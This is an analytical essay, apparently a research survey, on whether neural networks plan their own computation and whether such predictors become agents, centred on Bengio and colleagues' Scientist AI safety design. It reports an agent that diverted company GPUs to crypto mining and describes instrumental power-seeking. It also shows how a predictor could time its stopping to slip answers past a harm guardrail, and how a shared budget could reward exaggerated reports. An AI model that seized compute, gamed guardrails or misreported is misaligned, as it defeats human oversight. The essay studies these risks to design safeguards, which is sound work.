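Much of the evidence from inside networks comes from games, where it is easy to confuse planning moves with planning computation. Planning moves means representing what later actions would do to the board, while planning computation means representing what further thinking would do to the network's own answer. A chess player can have the first ability without the second, seeing ten moves ahead but having no idea whether another minute of thought would help.

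In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a maze. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the game by reinforcement learning, without giving them a model of how boxes move. The networks solved more puzzles when they had extra time before the first move, which suggested planning but did not demonstrate it.

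Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside such a network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers forced the network to pause for five moves, which gave it 15 extra internal updates, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

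To test whether the network used these routes, they built puzzles with a short path and a long one, and added the probes' vectors to the activations to favour the long one. Edits to the final layer made the agent take the long path in 98.8 per cent of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random vectors of similar size did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts, respectively. This is strong evidence that the network plans its moves.

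Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Of its 96 channels (layers of numbers laid out like the board), 59 store the plan. Erasing their contents reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. The network extends routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls produce negative signals that spread back along a route and erase dead ends, and where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers found the same main components in four other independently trained networks.

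The agent loses 0.1 points per move, so it should prefer short routes, and it generally does. Yet the strength of a route's signal does not reflect the route's length. A short route wins because it connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses its rival. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The network's behavior therefore generally fits the penalty on moves, even though its plan does not represent that penalty. A stopping rule could fit a penalty on computation in the same way.

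### Pacing to gain thinking time

The Sokoban networks also provide some evidence about the choice to keep thinking. The main network in these studies updates its internal state three times per move, so it can gain time only by making moves that change nothing. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that it sometimes does this by walking in a circle back to where it started without touching a box, which they call pacing.

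Most of the 13,702 cycles that the researchers recorded on puzzles of medium difficulty began in the first five moves. Forcing the network to pause for six moves at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with a pause of the same length, the network followed the same route for at least the next 30 moves in 60 per cent of puzzles. The plans also needed the extra time, since the decoded plan's accuracy was 51 on a 100-point scale at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 at similar moments without one. It then improved by 0.96 points per move instead of 0.60.

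These results make it very likely that pacing provides useful thinking time, but they do not show how the network decides to pace. It could wait to push until its plan connects a box to a target, which would be a threshold on the state of the plan. A probe trained to detect whether the network was in a cycle scored 31.0 out of 100, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes, and Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network probably does not represent that it is pacing. The probes they describe did not test for an estimate of how much further thinking would help, so the network could still have one.

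Once a puzzle has become unsolvable, the network walks in cycles until time runs out, even though more thinking can no longer help, so cycles are not always a sign of useful thought. Cycling is no worse than any other behavior at that point, because every move carries the same penalty.

The researchers also varied the penalty for thinking by training new versions of the network that could stand still for a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1 points, while a move still lost 0.1. As the penalty for standing still shrank, the networks stood still more and walked in circles less, which supports the view that pacing is mostly deliberate. But the total time they spent standing still and walking in circles stayed about the same or fell slightly, even though a smaller penalty should never reduce the amount of thinking that is worthwhile.

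Training also discounted future rewards by 3 per cent per move. For a 10-point reward 30 moves away, each move of delay loses about 0.12 points of present value, so halving the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the total loss from a pause by only about a quarter. Each version also trained with its own fixed penalty, and none of them ran with a different one afterwards.

A non-recurrent network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on the same game can plan its moves but cannot choose how long to think. Its internal plan was about as easy to decode as the recurrent network's. But it keeps no memory and computes the plan from scratch at every move, so extra moves do not improve the plan and it would gain nothing by pacing.

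### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network has 15 layers and processes each position once, then outputs a probability for every legal move. The paper uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker network doesn't, because these were the most likely to require look-ahead.

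In each puzzle, they replaced the activations for one square with activations from a slightly altered position. The destination of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, mattered unusually often. Replacing that square's activations in the tenth layer reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13. The most important of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the square changed in the altered position, had an average effect of 0.55. A simple probe could also predict the player's second move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy.

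The researchers do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position or compares several lines of play. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that the network considers more than one line and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

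A network can also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to test whether look-ahead fails on them or runs normally but is overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. Finding a planning process inside a predictor therefore would not show that the process controls when the predictor stops.

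Leela's network cannot choose how much to compute, so these results are evidence only about planning chess moves. They do show that a network can represent a later move and use it to choose the current one within a single forward pass. To plan its computation internally, a network would have to represent a later computation and use it to choose the current one.

Results from games also carry over imperfectly to predictors. The Sokoban networks learned from rewards for moves, and a premature push can make a puzzle unsolvable, so waiting helps a lot. A predictor trained on log loss gains whenever its credence moves slightly closer to the truth, and nothing it does before answering is irreversible. Leela's network is closer to a predictor in one respect, because systems of its kind learn move probabilities under log loss by imitating a search program's choices.

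### Signals that set the length of reasoning

Language models that write out their reasoning determine how long that reasoning runs. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length is set in advance. They trained a linear probe to predict the number of reasoning tokens from activations recorded after a model had processed a mathematics problem but before it began to reason. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the predicted and actual lengths correlated at above 0.8.

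They then compared the average activations at each level of difficulty with those for the easiest problems. The differences all pointed in almost exactly the same direction and grew larger as the problems got harder. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations lengthened the reasoning, and subtracting it shortened the reasoning, without changing the length of the final answer. Both worked mainly by changing the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning.

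This passes part of the intervention test, because editing an internal signal changes when the model stops. But Sheng and colleagues built the direction from differences in difficulty, so it may encode only that a problem looks hard. A difficulty cue that makes the end marker less likely would produce the same results, and would amount to a threshold that the model adjusts after reading the problem.

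Predicting how long reasoning will take is also different from predicting how much it will help. Suppose a signal inside a model predicts 8,000 tokens of reasoning on each of two problems. The reasoning would raise the chance of success from 10 to 90 per cent on the first problem, but only from 10 to 12 per cent on the second. A signal for length would be the same on both, whereas a metareasoner would skip the second problem under most penalties for token use. To test whether the signal tracks length or benefit, researchers could compare its strength on hard problems the model can solve by reasoning and on equally hard problems it has almost no chance of solving.

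The steering results suggest that the models' own stopping points are not optimal. Moderately lengthening the reasoning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a difficult competition from 50.4 to 55.0 per cent. On easy questions, the researchers could shorten the reasoning considerably without losing accuracy. Most of the models belong to the Qwen family, and the study provides no evidence about models trained with a penalty for computation.

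The forecasts that Manvi and colleagues trained avoid this confusion because they cover quality as well as length. The external search procedure that uses them also passes the test of changing its behavior when the penalties on time and computation change. When waiting time matters more, it starts more attempts at once and cuts off the slow ones early. When total computation matters more, it abandons weak attempts sooner and starts new ones only if they are likely to be worth the computation. The system therefore comes close to planning its computations, although there is no evidence that the network does so internally.

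### What information makes stopping pay

A network could vary its stopping time from question to question and gain almost nothing. *Where Cognition Lives* (Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transformers with 4 to 6 million parameters, which learned to work out the result of a series of shuffles of five items. Each network repeats an internal update and halts by PonderNet's method. Every question also carries a stake of 1 or 8 points, which is visible to the system but unrelated to the question's content.

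The researchers first fixed the number of steps from outside, and compared ways of dividing the same total among the questions. An even division won 0.467 of the available points, and a division by difficulty won 0.546. A calculation that took account of the stakes won 0.698. For each question, it chose the number of steps n that maximizes

ŝ × p̂(success | n) − λn

where ŝ is the estimated stake, p̂ is a learned estimate of the chance of success after n steps, and λ is the price per step. Suppose four more steps would raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, for a total price of 0.2. They are not worth taking when the stake is 1, because they gain only 0.1, but they are when the stake is 8, because they gain 0.8.

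The networks seemed to do far better when they halted by themselves, with a win rate of 0.921, than when they ran for a fixed number of steps. An audit traced the difference to how the researchers had read the answers. The output layer had learned to read a weighted average of a network's intermediate states, which is what a network outputs when it halts by itself. With a fixed number of steps, the output layer had to read a single state instead.

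Arrabal-Campos and colleagues then read every answer in the same way and gave each question the stopping pattern of a different question. This moved the stopping times by 1.44 steps on average but reduced the score by only 0.0011. Replacing the learned pattern with a flat one that had the same average number of steps reduced the score by 0.267. The networks had therefore learned a good general stopping pattern, but adapting it to each question barely improved the score.

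The trained networks also failed the stakes test. Even with a channel that carried the stakes to the halting mechanism, the correlation between a question's stake and the number of steps the networks took on it was −0.01, compared with 0.79 for the explicit calculation. The researchers explain that training removes information that the loss does not need. Networks trained with a loss weighted by the stakes scored 0.786 on the high-stakes questions, compared with 0.931 for networks that ignored the stakes. The weights let a few questions dominate training, which reduces the effective amount of data to 40 per cent.

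This is good evidence that sensitivity to stakes does not appear merely because the information is available. It is weaker evidence about a predictor whose training loss includes a stated penalty per step that varies. Using the stated penalty would lower that predictor's loss, so training would favor keeping the information.

The same study includes a task that resembles the exclusive-or test but has a longer chain of steps. A shuffled list shows which item follows which, and the solver must count the steps from one item to another. It cannot tell how many steps there are until it arrives. The small networks failed to learn this task in three attempts, so the study used Qwen2.5-14B, an existing language model, and cut off its written answers at different lengths.

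Allocating a fixed number of tokens by stakes as well as difficulty raised the score on this task from 0.754 to 0.885. On ordinary arithmetic, where progress is visible, taking stakes into account added only 0.019. Knowing the stakes therefore helps most when the solver must commit to a long computation before seeing any result. The model did not choose the cut-offs, so the experiment measures how much good stopping would improve the score but doesn't show whether the model can do it.

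Agreement among the language model's answers was also a poor signal for when to stop. In the main test, the most common of sixteen sampled answers to each question was wrong 83 per cent of the time. On a standard set of grade-school problems, the most common answer was wrong only 7 per cent of the time, so an agreement threshold that works well for one kind of question could fail badly on another.

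Arrabal-Campos and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are small, that the audit covers only PonderNet-style halting, and that the results might change if the stakes were related to the content of the questions. None of these studies trained a predictor on log loss with a penalty for computation that varied and was stated in each query. Researchers could test a network trained that way on penalties outside the training range, on pairs cut off after one step, and on equally uncertain queries, only some of which it can resolve. If it passed, they could look for its representation of the later results and edit it.

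## Whether a predictor that chooses its computations is an agent

A predictor that passed all of these tests and chose each computation for what later ones would yield would be an agent by one definition from decision theory. As Bengio and colleagues (2025) summarize it, a rational agent acts as though it has beliefs and preferences, and takes the actions that maximize its expected utility. In a metalevel decision process, the actions are computations and the utility is the final score minus a penalty for the computation used, so any network that followed the best policy would fit the definition.

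The disagreement is about how far such agency would extend. The predictor might choose computations only to get the present answer right, with no preference about anything outside its own estimates, or it might also make plans involving the machines it runs on, the people who question it and the events it predicts.

### The argument that choosing computations is agency

Bengio and colleagues (2026) raise the objection to their own design that competitive AI systems have to run experiments, gather information, ask targeted questions and adapt as they go, so a system that does none of this will lose out. A similar argument applies to computation. For the number near one million, a predictor that plans ahead to run Fermat's test gets three times the net value of one that follows the myopic rule. A developer who prevented a predictor from planning would give up that gain, while rivals might keep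 it.

Training could also produce a planner that nobody designed. An *inner optimizer* is a part of a trained network that searches for the options that score best by its own standard. Bengio and colleagues discuss the concern, which they trace to Evan Hubinger and co-authors in 2019, that such a search could optimize for goals that the training objective never rewarded. A network that plans its computations contains this kind of search, because it compares possible next steps by what they would gain.

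The most worrying part of the argument is that a predictor whose goal is accuracy would have a reason to seek more computing power. Many researchers expect any capable system with a lasting goal to develop instrumental subgoals, such as preserving itself and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. For accuracy, the most obvious resource is computing power. A predictor that has to stop after dividing by 7, 11 and 13 has an expected loss of 0.66 nats, and 19 more steps would remove nearly all of it. A longer time limit or a faster machine could supply those steps. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues adds that a system maximizing its long-term accuracy might do well by making the world more predictable.

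This motive grows with the number of queries the goal covers. More computation can improve the expected score on one yes-or-no query by at most 0.69 nats. Over a million such queries, it could improve the total by up to 690,000 nats, which might justify much more effort to obtain a better computer.

Some AI agents have already taken computing power without permission. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* recounts one case, which researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba described in a December 2025 preprint. Their agent connected to an outside address and diverted the company's graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. The agent was not a predictor and did not use the processors to improve its answers, so the case is evidence that agents can seize computing power, but not that a goal of accuracy leads them to do so.

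### What the argument establishes

Database software has chosen its own computations for decades. Before answering a query, a typical system estimates how long several methods of searching its tables would take, then runs the one with the shortest estimate. This planning makes it perform better than software that always uses the same method, but it has no preference about what the tables contain and never tries to obtain more servers.

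A predictor can therefore choose its computations without having goals beyond the current query. Concluding that it has preferences about the world requires two more premises, neither of which follows from metareasoning alone: that its standard of success extends beyond the current answer, and that some action available to it can affect something beyond that answer.

The database comparison is less reassuring about trained networks, because programmers wrote the database's measure of success and confined it to one query. A trained network ranks its computations by whatever standard training produced, and nobody wrote a limit into that standard.

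### The three pillars of agency

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues use a more demanding concept of agency than the one in decision theory. It has three "pillars", each a matter of degree:

- *Affordances* are the actions available to a system and the scope they give it to change the world.
- *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal.
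- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, including by reasoning.

*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, illustrates affordances by comparing a scale, which can only display weights, with a language model that can send emails and run code. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose a danger of escaping human control. They therefore pursue intelligence while limiting affordances and trying to eliminate goal-directedness. The Predictor's only action is to report a probability, and the training objective leaves it no choice of which one.

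One proposed test for goal-directedness is whether training gives a predictor a preference among outcomes. A classifier trained on log loss has no preference between its classes, but one trained with errors on one class counted double does. A uniform penalty on computation creates no such preference, because each step is penalized equally whatever the answer turns out to be. On this account, metareasoning makes a predictor more intelligent without giving it a goal.

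Whether such a predictor is an agent depends partly on the definition, because a preference about its own computations counts as a goal only if those computations are part of the environment. Treating them as separate from the environment is reasonable while they stay within a fixed budget, but less reasonable when further steps occupy processors that other people need or send requests to other computers.

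LawZero also distinguishes explicit agency, which engineers build into a visible control loop, from implicit agency, which arises in training without anyone specifying it. The search procedure that Manvi and colleagues placed outside their language model is an example of explicit agency. Planning that developed inside a network's weights would be implicit and much harder to inspect.

### Consequence-invariant training

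*Consequence-invariant training* does not reward a predictor for what happens in the world after its answers are released. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the training objective, the weight updates and the choice of which saved version to keep. For example, designers may not keep the version that made the fewest errors after release, because it might have succeeded by making its own forecasts come true. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, and later observations of those effects can enter the dataset for a future training run as ordinary records.

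Fornasiere and colleagues call such a training signal "myopic", meaning that it depends only on accuracy on the given query, which is different from the myopic rule for choosing computations. A predictor that begins Fermat's test to reach the 19th squaring plans many steps ahead in its own computation, but if training scores only its answer about that number, the signal is still myopic in their sense. Consequence-invariant training therefore permits metareasoning, and may even encourage it if it also penalizes computation.

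The formal definition uses relabellings of the future. Let σ be a relabelling that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The exact posterior has this property, but a real network usually lacks it because its errors are asymmetric. Bengio and colleagues therefore require only that the training process treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike.

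In one of their examples, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The predictor forecasts the chance of an upward move, and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the actual chance. A predictor could steer the number towards 5 by forecasting 3/4 whenever the number is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. But exchanging up and down is one of the permitted relabellings, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 3/4 at position 3 has to forecast 1/4 at position −3, and therefore cannot steer towards 5 from every starting point.

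The predictor can still steer towards 0, because the exchange does not move 0. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the prior contains. An outcome in which the predictor gains more computing power may have no mirror image with the same prior probability. If so, the formal symmetry does not prevent a preference for that outcome, and preventing it depends entirely on training never having rewarded it.

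### Statelessness and scarce computation

The Predictor is also *stateless*, meaning its answer depends only on the current query and it keeps no memory of earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that a goal-directed system needs a persistent state to keep track of its goal.

This argument is too strong. Statelessness makes long plans harder to carry out, but a network's weights persist and can hold a fixed goal. Bengio and colleagues count a chess-playing AI as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Leela's network could play for a win without remembering earlier positions, because the board shows the results of earlier moves. The wording of a query could similarly supply context that a network does not remember. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden agent might try to infer its situation from the question, and suggest leaving any mention of the AI out of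 the query or stipulating that its answer will have no effect.

Their 2025 paper also argues that scarce computation discourages hidden plans. The inference network never has as much computation as it could use, so spending some on an unrelated task, "such as coming up with a complex long-term plan for take-over", would make its predictions less accurate somewhere else. Theories in the world model that contain hidden goals are penalized twice, because they take more bits to write down and tend to predict the data less well.

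The strength of this effect depends on how often the network does the planning. If each step adds 0.03 nats to the loss, 100 steps of unrelated planning on every query would raise the average loss by 3 nats. Better answers to yes-or-no queries could not offset that increase, so training would almost certainly eliminate the planning. If the network did the same planning on only one query in a million, the average loss would rise by 0.000003 nats, which is probably too small to affect training.

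Scarcity also favours the other side, because it makes planning relevant computations worthwhile and extra computing power valuable. Its effect weakens as the computing budget grows, although the same paper presents additional computation as the way to make Scientist AI more trustworthy.

### The 2026 bound on dangerous Predictors

Even if no training signal rewards a harmful goal, training could still produce one by accident. The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the probability of this. Bengio and colleagues choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount, compared with withholding every answer. They measure the increase by the exact posterior. They then group Predictors with similar training loss into *loss bands*, and prove that at every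 step of training

Pr(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band under random initialization. C_bad limits how many times larger training can make that share within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is a few lines of algebra, and the theorem's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether the two factors are small. For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 messages from a chatbot to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They present this only as an illustration,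 since the theorem does not assume independence.

Independence is a poor assumption about the errors of a network with a goal, because one cause could produce all 10,000 of them. If one Predictor in a million contained a rule that lowered its estimates of harm whenever doing so served some plan, R_shell would be at least one in a million.

An appendix to the paper uses a geometric argument instead of assuming independence. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per query, and measures danger by the share of squared error in the few dimensions that matter for the harm. Suppose 100 dimensions out of a million matter, and a Predictor is dangerous if they contain at least 0.1 per cent of its squared error, ten times what they would contain on average. If all directions are equally likely, the appendix's formula puts the fraction of Predictors that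 are dangerous below 10^−304. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous Predictors may no longer be rare if harmful errors lie along directions in which Predictors with the same loss commonly differ.

### Whether the bound covers inner optimizers

Bengio and colleagues answer the concern about inner optimizers by arguing that the origin of the errors does not matter. To cause serious harm, an inner optimizer would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, and the theorem counts every Predictor that does so. The optimizer's goal would also have to either appear in the Explainer's stated reasons or make the Predictor's answers depart from the posterior, which would raise the loss. They concede that a network could hold beliefs it never expresses in words, so this second argument is incomplete.

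The bound formally covers inner optimizers, but it may not remain small, because training may favour them. Planning which computations to run can lower the loss, and nothing in consequence-invariant training discourages it. The planner's internal standard might be accuracy on the present query or accuracy over all the queries it will ever receive. If the training queries are independent and the network cannot influence later ones, both standards lead to the same behaviour and the same loss during training, but they could lead to different behaviour after release.

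This could make C_bad large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at initialization one Predictor in a million within some loss band contains a planner, that one planner in a thousand is dangerous, and that no other Predictor is. The dangerous share is then one in a billion. If training favours planners, without rewarding danger itself, so that half of the trained Predictors that reach the same band contain one, the dangerous share rises to one in 2,000, and C_bad must be at least 500,000.

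Bengio and colleagues accept that accidental links of this kind may exist but expect them to be weak. They suggest testing whether features of training, such as the size of the weight updates, predict which Predictors with similar loss are dangerous. Researchers could also test whether the presence of planning predicts this. They have not yet found a network that internally plans its computations, so nobody knows how common such planners are or what share of them would be dangerous.

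The paper acknowledges other limits. Neither factor can be computed in practice, and the claim that R_shell is small remains a conjecture. Searching for dangerous Predictors could refute the claim but not prove it. The guarantee also assumes that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. It does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents built around the Predictor or groups of interacting Predictors.

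For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result. As training computation grows, the Predictor approaches the posterior and inherits its safety. This result needs no bound on C_bad, but it holds only in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about a bounded predictor at any particular point in training.

### Bias in the choice of computations

Fornasiere and colleagues say that the generator in Scientist AI, which the 2026 paper calls the Explainer, does not have to be as neutral as the Predictor. It may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral estimator evaluates them.

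This would be enough if the estimator were exact. But a bounded estimator can give different answers by different routes. In the earlier example, it could give the conjecture a probability of 0.60 or 0.885, so whatever chooses the route also chooses between them.

A predictor's choice of when to stop computing can also express a preference, even if every estimate is calibrated. Suppose a guardrail blocks an answer when the estimated probability of harm reaches 0.0020. Half of the answers have an estimate of 0.0019, which further computation would move to 0.0015 or 0.0023 with equal chance. The other half have an estimate of 0.0021, which further computation would move to 0.0017 or 0.0025, again with equal chance. The guardrail releases half of the answers if the predictor always stops or always continues, but three-quarters if it stops below the limit and continues above it.

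An ordinary calibration check would not reveal this bias, and its effect on the predictor's log loss would be tiny. To detect it, an auditor would have to compare how long the predictor computes on either side of the limit. Calibration limits the damage, because every released answer has an estimate below 0.0020, so harm follows fewer than 2 in 1,000 of them on average. Consequence-invariant training does not encourage such a bias, but rewarding the predictor for getting answers released would.

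### The condition on tool calls

Some computations use outside tools, such as a database or a program that runs code. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues permit this if software around the Predictor makes the calls under explicit rules and the results enter the Predictor only as part of the query. If a learned component selects the calls, it should "define 'success' as improving J rather than achieving downstream effects", where J is the Predictor's training objective.

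This is a value-of-computation criterion, under which a computation's value is how much closer it brings the answer to the exact posterior. A component that followed this criterion and incurred a penalty for each call would be metareasoning about tools.

The choice of J matters because expected log loss includes both the predictor's error, which computing reduces, and the entropy of the exact probability, which can be reduced by changing the world.

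For example, suppose the exact probability that a server will be down at noon is 0.10, and the predictor reports 0.14. Its expected log loss is 0.33 nats, of which 0.007 comes from the error in its report. Now suppose a tool call would flood the server with requests and raise the probability to 0.99. If the predictor then reports 0.99, its expected loss falls to 0.06. Training that scored answers by what happened at noon would reward the call with 0.28 nats, while training that scored only the distance from the exact probability could reward it with at most 0.007.

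A small reward remains because a nearly certain event is easier to predict accurately. Designers could remove it by scoring the answer against the posterior for the question as it stood before the call. But then a search that found relevant new evidence would also earn nothing, because new documents supply data as well as saving computation.

The criterion is also hard to apply, since nobody can observe the exact posterior. Answers can be scored against outcomes instead, but this restores the incentive to interfere with events. One way to avoid this is to train the component only on events that were settled before training began, because no tool call can change them.

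A similar problem arises with experiments. Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose training a generator to suggest experiments based on how much information they would provide. People would then carry them out. They warn that such a system must not tamper with its sources of information. Fornasiere and colleagues add that Scientist AI should have no drive to seek new evidence. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions and leaves open which theory is correct.

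### Four cases

Whether metareasoning leads to preferences about the world depends on what the training process rewards, over what span it does so, and what the predictor can do. The answer differs between four designs.

| Design | What training rewards | Means | Does the step go through? | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping within one query | Accuracy on that query, minus the price of computing | Internal steps | No | The predictor computes longer when one answer would have a particular effect, although the value of computation is the same |
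| A budget shared across queries | Total accuracy on all of them | Internal steps, plus any influence of answers on later queries | Only if answers affect later queries | Reports change when an honest one would lead to a difficult follow-up question |
| A persistent state | Accuracy on one query, or on many if stored notes earn credit later | Internal steps and stored notes | Not through memory alone, but a long span makes it more likely | Answers change with stored material that has no bearing on the query |
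| Computations that call outside tools | Accuracy judged by events or by the posterior | Actions in the world | Yes if events are the standard, and only weakly if the posterior is | The predictor favours calls that make events predictable or bring lasting computing power |

A shared budget gives the predictor its first reason to take later queries into account, since a step saved now can be used later. This is harmless when the designers choose the queries in advance, as Zhao and colleagues did with their exams, because the model's answers cannot change them. In a conversation, however, an answer can affect which questions follow. Suppose a predictor's credence is 0.60, and an honest report would prompt a follow-up question on which it expects to lose 0.50 nats. A report of 0.90 would satisfy the user and end the conversation. The exaggeration adds 0.31 nats to the expected loss on the first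 question but avoids the follow-up, so it reduces the expected total by 0.19 nats. Training on the total would therefore reward dishonesty, even though the scoring rule is proper for each question.

The 2026 bound does not directly cover such a predictor. The remaining budget depends on earlier queries, so an answer that depends on it is not stateless. Designers could restore statelessness by presenting the whole batch as a single query, which would also prevent the answers from influencing what comes next.

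If a predictor keeps state between queries, whether it is an agent depends in large part on what it stores. A store of proved lemmas can save computation without representing anything about users or the predictor's own situation. But it changes the value of computation, because a lemma that is useless now may help with a hundred later queries. If training gives credit for those later gains, the network learns to use computation now to improve its future accuracy, and getting more computing power would serve the same end. Training provides no such incentive if it scores each query separately and gives no credit for later gains.

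A predictor with outside tools can acquire more computing power. Even if it is trained on single queries, it might learn to rent processors when the improvement to the current answer is worth more than the price. It would then already have a preference about the world, although a small one, because improving a single answer can justify little spending. This preference is more troublesome if the price in training is lower than the cost to other people.

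An experiment could separate this limited motive from the one that the instrumental argument predicts. Researchers could offer a predictor two ways to get 20 more steps. One reduces its score by 0.10 nats and applies only to the current query, while the other reduces it by 0.15 nats and applies to every later query as well. A predictor whose standard of success ends with the current answer has no reason to accept the additional 0.05-nat reduction. If a predictor trained only on single queries consistently chose the second option because the extra steps would last, its planning would have extended beyond the current query.
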